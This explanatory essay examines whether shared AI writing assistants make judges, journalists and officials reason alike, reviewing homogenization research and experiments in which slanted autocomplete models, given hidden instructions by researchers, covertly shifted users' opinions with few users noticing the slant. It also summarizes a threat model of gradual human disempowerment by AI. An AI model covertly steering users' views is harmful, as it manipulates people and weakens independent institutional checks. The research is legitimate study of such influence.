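# How shared AI writing assistants may make judges, journalists and officials reason alike

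## The claim and what would count as evidence for it

A large language model (LLM, or "model") is a program, trained on large amounts of text, that produces text in reply to a request. An AI writing assistant is any tool built on such a model that suggests, drafts, edits or summarizes text for a person who remains the author. Some judges, journalists and government officials now use these assistants in their daily work, and a few companies supply most of the models behind them.

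Courts, the press and public agencies also watch one another. A judge can overturn an agency's decision, a reporter can expose a bad judgment, and an inspectorate can find what both overlooked. Institutions expected to find one another's mistakes in this way are separate checks. A check is most useful when the person doing it might reach a different answer. If the official, the judge and the reporter all prepared with much the same assistant, they may be less likely to reach different answers, even though each signs a separate document. Researchers call a decrease in the differences between people's texts or judgments homogenization.

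### The claim as a chain

The claim has four links, and it needs all of them:

1. Professionals in separate institutions use similar models.
2. Those models lean in similar directions, so that the same question tends to bring back the same points and the same omissions.
3. The lean passes into what users write and think.
4. The institutions therefore miss the same things.

Any of these links can fail while the others hold. A court's research tool may draw on documents that a newsroom's chatbot does not use. Models may share a prose style but differ on the merits of a case. Users may keep a model's phrasing but reject its substance. Even if an official and a judge reason alike, a claimant's lawyer may catch a mistake they share. If each of the four links has an 80 per cent chance of holding, given that the earlier ones hold, the chance that all of them hold is about 41 per cent. In practice,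 each link can hold partially, so the size of each effect matters as much as whether it exists.

### Who raised the worry

The general version of the claim comes from psychology and computer science. *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani, 2025) starts from how models are trained. They learn to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one), which favours likely continuations over rare ones. The training text also over-represents English-speaking and better-off populations, so the output drifts towards what is typical of those groups. People then use that output in their own writing, and some of it becomes training text for later models. The paper traces this narrowing through language, perspective and reasoning. On reasoning, it suggests that the explicit step-by-step style now common in models may come to define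 what users regard as a proper argument. People who don't use the models may also feel pressure to conform. Sourati told Grimmett, in *AI may be making us think and write more alike*, that he would feel pressure to match the people around him if they all spoke in one way.

Grimmett, who writes for the researchers' own university, calls the version of the paper that *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* published in March 2026 an opinion paper, while the preprint is labeled a review. The paper synthesizes existing studies, mainly of college essays, Reddit posts, scientific writing and idea generation. Applying its argument to courts and public agencies extends it beyond those settings. The paper also lists the long-term effects of relying on models as an open question, for lack of studies that follow the same people over time.

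The institutional version of the claim appeared a few months earlier and is much more pessimistic. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, cultures and states serve people partly because people vote and buy things, and partly because these systems need human labour and thought to run. Its example of the second reason is law. Officials and judges apply the law with discretion, and that discretion ties the state to human values. As AI takes over more of the thinking, the tie weakens without anyone planning it. Politicians might still formally make the decisions but ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law is. Review of AI decisions might also rely on AI.

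Kulveit and colleagues consider the objection that separate systems will restrain each other. They reply that one system's influence on another can be harmful as easily as corrective, as when tobacco companies used their money to shape both policy and public attitudes. They add that relying on one system to restrain another puts more burden on the first, and that the incentives to adopt AI affect every system at once. This last point matters most for courts, newsrooms and agencies, because they are less useful as checks on one another when all are under the same pressure.

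Still, *Gradual Disempowerment* is mostly about AI that replaces people, and it relies on argument and historical analogy. It has only a short passage on assistance that leaves a person as author, which describes how suggested phrasings guide what people create. The paper's conclusion, that humanity could permanently lose control of its future, is also much stronger than the four-link claim. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, identifies uninterrupted technological progress as an assumption they share. The four-link claim doesn't need that assumption, because present-day models would be enough if people use them in the way the chain describes.

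### What an assistant does, and what a signature shows

Professionals can use an AI assistant at any stage of writing. During research, it lists sources or considerations, and the user may never look for what the list omits. When it condenses a file of several hundred pages into two, it selects the important material before the professional starts to read. An outline from the assistant sets the order of the issues and often determines which one decides the matter. When it writes a draft, it supplies the reasons as well as the sentences. When it edits, it makes the user's text smoother and sometimes changes the emphasis. In co-writing, a person accepts, changes or rejects the model's suggestions while composing.

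When a person uses a model matters more than how many of the words it wrote. A judge who reads a model's summary and then writes every sentence herself may produce a judgment that contains no model text but still depends heavily on what the model selected. A colleague who reasons alone and then has a model polish the prose produces a judgment with model text but independent reasoning. An AI-text detector, which estimates whether a model wrote a text, could at best flag the colleague's judgment. Sourati and colleagues cite work by Qin and others in which the harm to creativity and confidence was most pronounced when people used a model early in forming ideas. They also cite Dang and others, who found that writers tended to pick from a model's continuations, in effect deferring to it whenever the output was good enough.

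A signature shows who is responsible for a document, but not who found the cited authorities, chose the facts or thought of the counter-argument. That was true long before AI, because law clerks draft for judges and junior staff draft for ministers. Those clerks and junior staff are different people with different educations, whereas the same AI model can draft for both judges and ministers.

Whether the signer corrects the assistant depends in part on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough scrutiny. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a study of software auditing, summarizes the research on human users and separates errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which they miss a problem the aid did not flag. Where people are meant to act as separate checks, omissions look more dangerous, because nothing on the page prompts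 the reader to look again. The same summary notes that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the machine's output is easy compared with doing the task alone. A lawyer can check a citation in a minute, but to check that a summary left nothing out, she has to read the file the summary was meant to save her from reading.

People also check automated output less when checking takes effort or their workload is high. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment with 2,784 participants, who corrected an AI system's errors less often when the correction took effort. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) draws on a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey of studies from aviation, medicine and the military, in which people skipped independent verification most under cognitive load. Staff in a busy court or benefits office work under that kind of load.

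Professionals may nonetheless do better than the typical experimental subject. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used crowd workers who had no stake in the task or knowledge of it. When domain experts did tasks that matched their real work, the evidence of automation bias was much weaker or absent. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), participants from the United States Military Academy at West Point were less likely than the general public to follow incorrect AI advice on an identification task. These results are a reason to give more weight to trials with working judges or officials than to online panels. However, they mostly concern whether people accept a wrong recommendation and provide little evidence on whether they notice a missing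 fact.

### Four levels of convergence

"Alike" can mean different things here, and an invented case helps to separate them. A woman loses her disability benefit because she missed a medical assessment. A hospital letter deep in her file shows that she was an in-patient that day. An official writes the refusal, a judge hears her appeal, and a reporter looks into the case for a story on benefit cuts. Each asks an AI assistant to summarize the file, and all three summaries leave out the letter.

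| Level | What convergence would look like in this case |
|---|---|
| Wording | All three texts contain the phrase "failed to engage with the assessment process". |
| Framing | All three present the case as a question of the claimant's compliance, and none as a question of the agency's duty to ask why she was absent. |
| Reasons | All three rely on the same ground: the agency sent notices, and she gave no explanation. |
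| Conclusions | The official refuses, the judge upholds the refusal, and the reporter decides that there is no story. |

Framing here means the choice of which facts, causes and values a text puts forward when it presents an issue.

Evidence of similarity at one level does not establish similarity at the next, because either can occur without the other. The judge could borrow the phrase about failing to engage and still allow the appeal, having found the letter herself. She could also uphold the refusal on an unrelated ground, such as the appeal being late, so that the conclusions match but the reasons differ. Two texts can make the same argument with hardly a phrase in common. So a study that finds words typical of chatbots spreading through court judgments supports a claim about wording, but any further claim requires reading the reasons.

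What people write can also differ from what they think. Some experiments measure attitude shift, which is how much the views people report after a task with an assistant differ from those of people who did the task without it. Survey answers are better evidence of what people think than word counts are, but they are still only indirect evidence of how a judge would rule in a contested case.

Matching conclusions are also ambiguous evidence. If the hospital letter did not exist and the woman had simply ignored the notices, all three conclusions would be correct. Courts and agencies work hard to treat like cases alike, and it would be good if an assistant helped them do so. The four-link claim specifically predicts correlated errors, which are mistakes that occur together more often than they would if each judgment were made independently.

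### How researchers measure similarity

The simplest method is to count shared phrases. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, asked models from different companies for a short description of an iPhone case, and DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both produced "Elevate your iPhone with our". Anyone can verify such a match. But the method misses paraphrase, and in law it finds a lot of meaningless overlap, since every judgment on a statute quotes the statute.

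To get at meaning, researchers turn each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents what the text means. They treat two lists, *a* and *b*, as arrows and calculate the cosine of the angle between them:

similarity = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

A value of 1 means that the arrows point the same way, and a value near 0 means that the texts are largely unrelated. Jiang and colleagues collected 50 answers per model to each of 100 open-ended requests. The average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, whereas answers paired at random from the whole pool scored between 0.1 and 0.2. This is the most direct evidence for the claim that models lean in similar directions.

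This comparison is too easy, though, because two answers to the same request share a topic and a format whatever ideas they contain. Jiang and colleagues describe the random pairs as a reference for the scale, not a matched baseline. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, built a harder test from pairs of answers to the same request that expressed different ideas. The typical pair scored 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20 and 32 per cent of pairs passed 0.8, the threshold for convergence. The original same-request pairs still passed 0.8 two to three times as often. But neither team measured how similar people's answers to those requests would be, so we don't know how much of the similarity is peculiar to models, and Schaeffer and colleagues leave open whether the effect is real.

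Coding the content gets round some of this. A reader, or another model, labels each text by the idea or argument in it, and the researcher counts the labels. Schaeffer and colleagues did this for 750 metaphors about time from 15 models and found a river in 80.5 per cent of them. Their count contradicts the earlier description of two main clusters, yet it leaves a striking amount of agreement on one image. (Time was among the least varied of the twelve topics they tried.) They express the spread as an effective number of ideas,

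*N* = exp(−Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ),

where *p*ᵢ is the share of idea *i*. Three equally common ideas give *N* = 3. Applied to ten benefit refusals of which eight rest on non-attendance and the other two on a different ground each, the formula gives about 1.9, although a plain count would list three grounds. For reasons in judgments or news stories this kind of coding is the natural instrument. It is slow, and it depends on whoever draws up the labels.

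Agreement in outcomes is the last measure and the easiest to misread. If an agency refuses 90 per cent of claims and a tribunal, deciding independently, would also refuse 90 per cent, the two agree in 82 per cent of cases by chance (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). A high rate of agreement therefore needs a baseline, just as a high cosine does. It also needs a standard of correctness, or shared good judgment will be counted as a shared fault. The most informative experiment would plant known mistakes in realistic files, have one professional decide each case and another review it, and vary whether the two used the same model, different models or none. Its main measure would be how often the reviewer missed a mistake that the first professional had also missed.

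## Experiments with autocomplete that favours one side

The claim's third link is that a model's lean influences what users write and think. To test this, researchers can give some people an opinionated model, deliberately set up to produce text supporting one side of a question more often than the other, and compare their texts and views with those of people who write unaided. Most of these experiments use autocomplete. When the writer pauses, a suggested continuation appears in grey after the cursor, and the writer can press a key to accept it.

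### Social media, for and against

The original result comes from Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*. They recruited 1,506 American adults through Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in studies, and asked them to reply to a Reddit-style post on whether social media is good for society. One group wrote alone. A second group had an assistant that suggested arguments that social media is good, and a third had one that suggested arguments that it is bad. Both assistants used GPT-3, an OpenAI model of the time, with hidden instructions to favour one side. A suggestion appeared about a second and a half after the participant stopped typing.

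Another 500 people then rated the posts sentence by sentence. Unaided writers argued that social media is good in 28 per cent of their sentences and bad in 38 per cent. Writers with the favourable assistant were 2.04 times as likely as unaided writers to argue that it is good, and those with the critical assistant were 2.0 times as likely to argue that it is bad. These figures come from a logistic regression, which normally gives odds ratios. If these are odds ratios, the share of favourable sentences rose from 28 to about 44 per cent, rather than doubling.

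The effect on attitudes was smaller than the effect on the writing. In a survey after the task, 45 per cent of those who had used the favourable assistant said that social media is good for society, compared with 35 per cent of the unaided writers. Researchers often express such differences as *d*, the gap between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how widely individuals vary). *d* was about 0.5 for the writing, while for the survey it was 0.22 with the favourable assistant and 0.19 with the critical one. If views follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.22 means that a randomly chosen person from the favourable group would hold a more favourable view than a randomly chosen unaided person about 56 times in 100, compared with 50 if there were no effect.

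So participants' texts shifted more than twice as far as their views. Haste may explain part of the gap, since paid participants gain by accepting whatever appears and finishing early. The texts of people who took less than 160 seconds shifted most, by 0.38 on a scale from −1 to 1. But the texts of people who took four to six minutes still shifted by 0.20, and on average participants wrote 63 per cent of their sentences without accepting any of the model's words.

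The design has a weakness in how it measures change. Jakesch and colleagues didn't ask for people's views before the task, because stating a view might have committed them to it. They asked afterwards what participants had believed beforehand, and the assistant had shifted those answers too, by 14 per cent of a standard deviation. Some people seem to have misremembered their earlier opinion as closer to the model's than it was. But the comparison between groups doesn't depend on those memories. The mere presence of an assistant can't explain the result either, because the two assistants moved people in opposite directions.

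### Harder topics and a failed warning

Technology Networks reported that the team behind the 2023 study had repeated the experiment on a different topic with a similar outcome. A much larger follow-up, Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues' *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, appeared in *Science Advances* in March 2026. It includes two preregistered experiments (the team fixed the analysis in advance) with 2,582 participants in total. Four of the five researchers behind the 2023 study also worked on this one, so it is a replication across topics and models but not an independent one.

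The fullest account of the design is in Dolan's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (2026). In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote about standardized testing in education. Some wrote alone, and some received suggestions of about 24 words from GPT-3.5 that favoured testing. A third group read a fixed list of the model's arguments before writing without help. The survey afterwards mixed the question on testing with unrelated ones to hide the study's purpose. On a scale from 1 for "no" to 5 for "yes", people who had used the assistant were nearly half a point closer to its position than those who wrote alone. An average shift of that size would result if about half the group moved one step, say from "not sure" to a mild yes.

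The assistant also shifted people's opinions more than the list did. The shift appeared even among the roughly 30 per cent of its users who accepted none of its suggested words.

The second experiment fixed the weakness in the 2023 design by measuring the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before they wrote. Each person was given one of four topics: the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The model was GPT-4, and its slant was liberal on some topics and conservative on others. Participants who saw its suggestions moved from their earlier positions towards the model's, while the control group did not shift. The 2023 team had picked social media partly because few people have entrenched views on it, so the death penalty is a tougher test. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* describes one suggestion on that topic,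 which completed a participant's "In my view" with the argument that capital punishment violates the Eighth Amendment. The US Supreme Court has never accepted that legal argument as a ground for abolishing the penalty outright.

Few participants noticed the slant. About three-quarters of those with an assistant called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News. In the 2023 study, 10 per cent of people whose own view matched the model's slant found its suggestions unbalanced, compared with 30 per cent of those who disagreed with it. A slant is therefore harder to see when the reader agrees with it, which weakens any check that depends on a second reader with the same leanings as the first.

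Williams-Ceci and colleagues also tested whether warnings would help. They told some participants about the bias before the task and others straight after it, but neither message reduced the shift. Reports differ on how blunt the messages were. Science News likens them to the standard notice that a chatbot can make mistakes, but Mor Naaman, the senior researcher, says in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write* that the team told people the AI would be biased, or had been. If so, the failure is more troubling, because participants had a specific reason to be on guard. One plausible explanation is that writers who are warned know something is missing but still don't have it. The 1,097 participants were spread over several conditions and four topics, so the study could have missed a small benefit.

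What people are told about an assistant can still change how they use it. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) found that people relied less on an AI presented as having values. The assistant in that study also offered autocomplete suggestions of ten words or fewer. But relying less on an assistant may not be enough to keep it from shifting people's views, because people who accepted none of the slanted assistant's suggestions shifted too.

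### How a suggestion could change a view

Williams-Ceci told Dolan that her team had not designed the experiments to isolate a mechanism. The experiments still narrow the range of possible mechanisms, and later work on the 2023 data narrows it further.

The model's arguments may have persuaded people, but that can't fully explain why their posts favoured its side. If people had been persuaded argument by argument, their posts should have moved towards the model's side as they went on, but in the 2023 experiment the slant was there from the first sentence and stayed roughly constant. Reading the arguments as a list also had less effect than seeing them while writing.

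A second possible explanation is that the suggestions interrupt writers' thinking. In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 people while replaying their writing sessions to them, and analysed the logs of 1,291 sessions from the 2023 experiment. People normally start writing by searching their own memory, but the interviewees said that when they paused to think, a suggested sentence appeared and they began to consider whether they agreed with it. One of them, a trained writer, started typing fast enough to keep the suggestions from appearing.

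The logs fit this account. Assisted writers took about 31 per cent of their text from the model but finished only about 7.5 per cent sooner than unaided writers. Suggestions were on their screens for around 110 seconds of a session of about 250 seconds. If suggestions had appeared during the unaided writers' pauses, they would have been visible for only 72 seconds. Bhat and colleagues treat the difference of about 40 seconds as a low estimate of the time people spent judging the model's sentences.

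The suggestions also changed what people wrote about. People with the critical assistant wrote more about addiction, bullying and loneliness, and people with the favourable one wrote more about global connection. The odds that a topic appeared in an essay were 3.97 times as high when the writer had seen at least one suggestion on it. In the words people typed themselves, the odds were still 1.65 times as high. These ratios probably overstate the suggestions' influence, because someone who starts a sentence about addiction will get suggestions about addiction. The differences between the groups don't have this problem, because people were assigned an assistant at random.

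Being interrupted by suggestions can explain why people who accept none of them still shift their opinions. Two interviewees disliked the model's stance so much that they wrote against it, and so wrote about the topics in its suggestions. For courts and newsrooms, this influence on topics may matter more than the shift in opinion, because suggestions can determine which issues a writer discusses even if she rejects all of them.

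A third explanation is that writing an argument commits the writer to it. Psychologists suggest that people may adjust their views to match what they have just written, or infer their views from their own text. Alternatively, the arguments they wrote may be the easiest to recall when they answer the survey. The weaker effect of the list favours these explanations, and Williams-Ceci and colleagues conclude that the model influences people partly by getting them to put its viewpoint into their own writing. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), a study of conversations with language models, treats model wording in a person's own text as a possible channel of influence distinct from reading the output.

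But the comparison with the list doesn't cleanly test commitment, because the list came before the writing and was the same for everyone, while autocomplete appeared repeatedly and responded to what each person had just typed. The participants who accepted nothing are also hard to explain under a strict version of the theory, although they might have committed themselves in their own words, as the topic counts suggest people do. They chose to refuse the suggestions, so random assignment only partly protects the comparison between them and the control group. That choice probably biased the result against the finding, though. In the 2023 study, people who disagreed with the model accepted less from it, so those who accept nothing should start out further from its position than average.

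Suggestions might also look like common opinion or expert opinion. There is more support for the expert explanation. In the 2023 experiment, 84 per cent of participants who shared the model's view called it knowledgeable, and only 15 per cent of those who disagreed with it said that it was not. An interviewee in *Reactive Writers* thought the sentences read as if somebody had researched the subject, and after a while he accepted them without reading to the end. Yet participants' comments gave little sign that they felt obliged to follow the assistant. The common-opinion explanation remains untested, because the 2023 survey asked whether the assistant had expertise, not whether most people agree with it.

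On balance, the data best fit a combination of interruption and some form of commitment. The suggestion directs the writer's attention to a topic, which she then makes her own by adding examples from her life. Bhat and colleagues propose a similar sequence, but note that their study is not strictly causal.

### From paid volunteers to professionals

These experiments differ from professional work in several ways, and not all of the differences make professionals safer.

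Jakesch and colleagues deliberately chose a strong slant to find out what was possible. Of the complete sentences that GPT-3 suggested in 2023, 86 per cent supported the intended side, so the results don't show how far a mild slant would move people. The strong slant also took some effort to maintain. In early trials, when a writer argued firmly for the other side, the model's suggestions began to shift towards the writer's view. The team had to insert a second hidden instruction just before the writer's latest sentence to correct this. An ordinary assistant with a mild slant and no such instruction may simply produce suggestions that match the view of a judge who has made up her mind. It would have more influence on a judge who is still undecided, which is also when people tend to ask for help.

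Knowing about a subject may protect people from being swayed. Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built a tool, described in *The As-If Machine*, that people use to co-write a story about their own life under some policy. In one experiment, with 1,007 participants, the story was about waiting 14 months for a specialist because of cuts to research training grants. In another, with 894, it was about a cyberattack on satellites. The control groups included people who used the same tool to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity. Compared with them, people who wrote about satellites became much more supportive of satellite security, by 0.67 standard deviations. Support for science funding rose by only 0.10, which was not statistically significant.

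Among participants more familiar with science funding, the effect on attitudes was close to zero, the nearest thing to a null result in these experiments. But "more familiar" meant only a self-rating above 2 on a seven-point scale, so these participants were not necessarily experts. In the satellite experiment, the more familiar participants shifted too. The tool also presents a personal story instead of supplying arguments for an essay, so the comparison with slanted autocomplete is loose. Still, the pattern suggests that professionals are most exposed outside their specialism. A judge who knows the law of evidence may know very little about the medical condition or software at issue in a case.

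The experiment closest to a professional decision is in *Writing with AI Can Reduce Gender Bias in Hiring Evaluations* (Liu, Lee and Bai, 2026). It asked 672 people, again from Prolific, to assess two equally qualified candidates for a financial analyst job, Jennifer and John. The autocomplete always offered neutral phrases for John, but for Jennifer it offered neutral phrases, phrases about warmth, or phrases about competence such as "courageous and decisive". Participants couldn't see the résumés while they wrote their evaluations, but they could see those evaluations when they later rated the candidates. Professionals who work from notes on a long file are in a similar position.

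When the suggested phrases were about competence, participants rated Jennifer as more competent and more often chose her to lead a difficult project, and the salary gap in John's favour disappeared. They were also less keen to work with her. The hiring choice did not change significantly, and most participants in every condition still preferred John. In the terms of the earlier benefits case, the framing and supporting judgments changed but the conclusion did not, at least in a choice between two people. Liu and colleagues found no evidence that decisions shifted more among people who saw or accepted more suggestions. Their experiment also shows that slanted suggestions can work against an existing bias, so this kind of influence is not necessarily harmful.

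Trained professionals can still be influenced by machine output. In *Automation bias in teachers' evaluation of student writing*, teachers who saw a report with a high estimated share of AI text said they would be more likely to demand revisions or ask the student to explain how the work was done. The study bears only indirectly on co-writing, because it measured stated intentions and the machine output was an assessment of someone else's text.

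The remaining difference is that participants in the essay experiments were accountable to nobody. A losing party can challenge a judge's reasons on appeal, and a newspaper may have to print a correction. Knowing this, professionals may slow down. Slower writers in the 2023 experiment did shift less, but they had chosen their own pace and may already have been more careful people. Liu and colleagues made participants justify their hiring choice in at least 30 words, but nobody could challenge the justification. An appeal is also less likely to catch an omission than a bad reason, especially if the losing party's lawyer prepared with a similar assistant.

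The experiments are least informative about other ways professionals use assistants. Someone who asks a chatbot for a summary or a full draft doesn't see suggestions as she writes, and may rely on the model far more. Editing carries its own risk, because a model asked to correct an essay's grammar can change its claims, as *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) found.

### How long the shift lasts

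The autocomplete experiments measured attitudes in the same session as the writing. Dolan says it is unknown whether the shift lasts for weeks or builds up with repeated use. The nearest evidence comes from conversations in which a model openly argues with people. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), British adults spent about nine minutes on average discussing political issues with a model instructed to persuade them. A month after conversations with GPT-4o, between 36 and 42 per cent of the immediate effect remained. *Deflecting the Value Compass*, by contrast, describes the shift in people's value priorities after talking to a model as temporary.

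If autocomplete behaves like those conversations, more than half of the shift would fade within a month. That would be somewhat reassuring about the general public's views, but a judge or official signs a judgment or benefits refusal while the effect is fresh, and the decision stands after the effect fades. Someone who uses the same assistant every working day may also never go long enough without it for the effect to wear off.

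## Experiments on whether assisted writers produce similar texts

An assistant with no deliberate slant can still make people's texts alike by offering many of them the same good suggestion. Each writer who accepts it may produce a better text, while the texts as a group lose variety.

### How better texts can add up to less variety

Suppose four residents write to their town council about whether to close the main street to cars. Working alone, each makes two points from experience. With an assistant, each keeps one of those points and adds the two that the assistant suggests to everyone, cleaner air and fewer accidents.

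| Writer | Alone | With the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Shopkeeper | lost trade, early deliveries | cleaner air, fewer accidents, lost trade |
| Nurse | ambulance access, noise at night | cleaner air, fewer accidents, ambulance access |
| Bus driver | longer routes, missed connections | cleaner air, fewer accidents, longer routes |
| Wheelchair user | disabled parking, high kerbs | cleaner air, fewer accidents, disabled parking |

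Each letter now makes three points instead of two, so someone grading them one at a time will probably see an improvement. But the council hears six different points instead of eight, and any two letters share two of their three points, when before they shared none. The effective number of ideas, which accounts for how often each appears, falls from 8 to about 4.8. Nobody mentions the high kerbs, and a councillor who reads only one letter can't tell that anything is missing.

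### Essays, stories and emails

Real effects are much smaller than in this example. Padmakumar and He (2023), in *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*, hired 38 people with writing or copyediting experience through the freelance site Upwork. In each session a writer produced three essays of about 300 words on different topics: one alone; one with GPT-3, a base model trained only to continue text; and one with InstructGPT, an instruction-tuned model that OpenAI had trained further on human feedback. When writers pressed a key, they saw five suggested continuations. They had to ask for suggestions at least five times per essay but could reject them all. They accepted about 70 per cent, and each model supplied roughly a third of the text in the essays written with it.

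Padmakumar and He then used another model to reduce each of the 300 essays to a list of about seven key points. They measured how much wording the lists on the same topic shared, on a scale from 0 to 1. Essays that people wrote alone scored 0.154, those written with GPT-3 scored 0.158 and those written with InstructGPT scored 0.166. Only the InstructGPT essays were significantly more alike than the unaided ones, by about 8 per cent. Each set of 100 essays contained nearly 700 key points. The InstructGPT set had roughly 20 to 45 fewer distinct points than the unaided set, depending on how similar two points had to be to count as one.

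People used the two models equally, so the amount of use does not explain the difference between their results. When a writer asked for suggestions, InstructGPT's five continuations resembled one another more than GPT-3's did (0.20 against 0.11 on the same kind of scale). Training on human feedback therefore seems to narrow the range of suggestions a model offers. The assistants that professionals use today have generally had some such training, so the InstructGPT result is more relevant to them.

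Padmakumar and He also used keystroke records to separate the model's words from the writer's. The extra repetition came from the model's text, while the phrases people typed themselves were as varied as in unaided essays. In *Reactive Writers*, by contrast, Bhat and colleagues analysed logs from the social media experiment by Jakesch and colleagues and found that people who had seen a suggestion on a topic were more likely to raise that topic in their own words. One possible reason for the difference is that Padmakumar and He's writers asked for suggestions, whereas in the social media experiment suggestions appeared whenever a writer paused. Also, for key points, Padmakumar and He could only compare users of one model with users of the other, so they would have missed any influence that both models had.

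An experiment on fiction shows the trade-off between individual quality and collective variety more clearly. Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults. One group worked without AI, a second could request one three-sentence idea from GPT-4, and a third could request up to five. Another 600 people rated the stories before learning whether the writers had received help. Stories by writers with access to one idea scored 5.4 per cent higher for novelty and 3.7 per cent higher for usefulness, meaning roughly how publishable they were, than those written without AI. For writers with access to five ideas, the gains were 8.1 and 9.0 per cent.

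But the stories also became more alike. On a 100-point scale, a story's similarity to the average of the others in its group rose by 0.87 points with one idea and 0.72 with five. Unaided stories varied by only 8.1 points on this measure, so the increase was about a tenth of the full range. A choice of five ideas from one model therefore did little to preserve variety. (The writing experiment in *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (2026) compares a single assistant with a pair that have different roles.)

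The quality gains went mostly to people who had scored low on a creativity test, and their stories became about as good as those of the high scorers. Doshi and Hauser liken the result to a social dilemma, in which a choice benefits each person but leaves the group worse off. An editor who reviews one draft at a time would have good reason to recommend the assistant but would not be able to notice that the drafts were becoming more alike.

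Writers can also converge on one group's habits. For *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) recruited 60 Indians and 58 Americans to write in English about a favourite food, festival and public figure, and then to write an email asking their boss for two weeks' leave. Some had autocomplete from GPT-4o, which was not instructed to favour any culture, and others wrote without AI. The average similarity between Indian and American texts was 0.48 without AI and 0.54 with it.

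To find out whose style had shifted towards the other's, the researchers compared assisted writers from each country with unaided writers from the other. AI brought Indians closer to Americans' unaided style (*d* = 0.22) than it brought Americans to Indians' (*d* = 0.12). The researchers also trained a program to guess a writer's country. For the leave emails, which gave people little reason to name a dish or a film star, its accuracy fell from 83 per cent without AI to 60 per cent with it. Better grammar doesn't explain this, because AI reduced errors by similar amounts in both groups.

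The Indian participants mostly resisted the assistant's choice of subject. Its first suggestion for a festival was always Christmas, but only 5 of the 36 Indians who used it wrote about Christmas, a similar proportion to those who wrote without it (3 of 24). They resisted its descriptions less. One unaided essay on Diwali described worshipping the goddess Laxmi and lighting earthen lamps, while an assisted one focused on sweets, gifts and family gatherings. If this happens in professional writing, an official who knows a claimant's community well could choose the right issue but leave out details that only that official would have noticed.

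The results are less certain than the significance tests suggest, because the tests treat thousands of pairs of texts as separate observations although all the texts come from 118 people. But *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026) later found a similar effect in research abstracts, where traces of an author's native language weakened when a model rewrote the text. The paper calls this an upper bound, because many researchers don't use models and those who do probably don't let them rewrite everything.

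Two other later studies qualify the early results. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, essays by heavy users formed a small cluster of their own, while people who used the model only for advice or as a search tool wrote essays closer to unaided ones. In *Designing human and generative AI collaboration*, individual stories mixed more genres when AI did more of the creative work, with an average of 4.07 genres in the group that relied on it most and 3.45 without AI. But those stories also drew less on personal experience and more on popular genres such as fantasy and science fiction, so, as with the letters to the council, each text contained more, but much of the added material was common to other texts.

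### What people ask the model to do

In most of these experiments, the AI offers suggestions or ideas while the person stays in charge of the text, as *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) points out. Someone who pastes in a draft and asks for a better one gives the model more control. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (Inoshita, Omura and colleagues, 2026) simulated this with 1,375 student essays on car-free cities and the US electoral college. GPT-5-mini rewrote each essay three times, with a different request each time, and also wrote 1,375 essays from scratch. GPT-5 then scored all 6,875 essays for quality and five structural features.

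The original essays averaged 2.69 out of 6 for quality, and all three requests raised this a great deal. They had different effects on how widely the essays varied:

| Request | Average quality | Spread in cohesion | Spread in originality of structure | Spread in argument depth | Spread in range of perspectives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improve this essay | 4.55 | −78% | −36% | −47% | +30% |
| Strengthen the argument, add counterarguments and rebuttals, improve the logic between paragraphs | 4.23 | −68% | −29% | +89% | +4% |
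| Rewrite it in your own way | 4.74 | −69% | −52% | −52% | +46% |

The percentages are changes in variance compared with the students' own essays. Under every request, the essays became more alike in cohesion, meaning how well their parts connect. After the plain request to improve the essay, the cohesion score of the least cohesive third rose from 2.09 to 4.07 out of 5, and that of the most cohesive third rose from 3.49 to 4.12. Few readers would regret this change, which mainly made weak essays easier to follow. The convergence in originality of structure had a clearer drawback, because the score of the 34 most original essays fell from 2.86 to 2.05, while that of the 505 least original rose from 1.00 to 1.72.

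On both essay topics, argument depth, the number of reasoning steps between claims and evidence, converged under the two vague requests but became more varied under the specific one. Inoshita and colleagues conclude that homogenization depends on how people use AI and isn't intrinsic to it.

The scores don't establish that much, because they measure how deeply an essay argues, not which arguments it makes. If the model had added the same counterargument to every essay on the electoral college, some essays could still have developed it further than others, and the depth scores would have spread out while the content converged. The scores for range of perspectives have the same problem. Students took no part in the rewriting, so they couldn't reject any changes, and the scoring and rewriting models came from the same company. The specific request may well be the better one to make, but an official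 and a judge who both ask for counterarguments could receive the same ones.

### Style may converge while content stays the same

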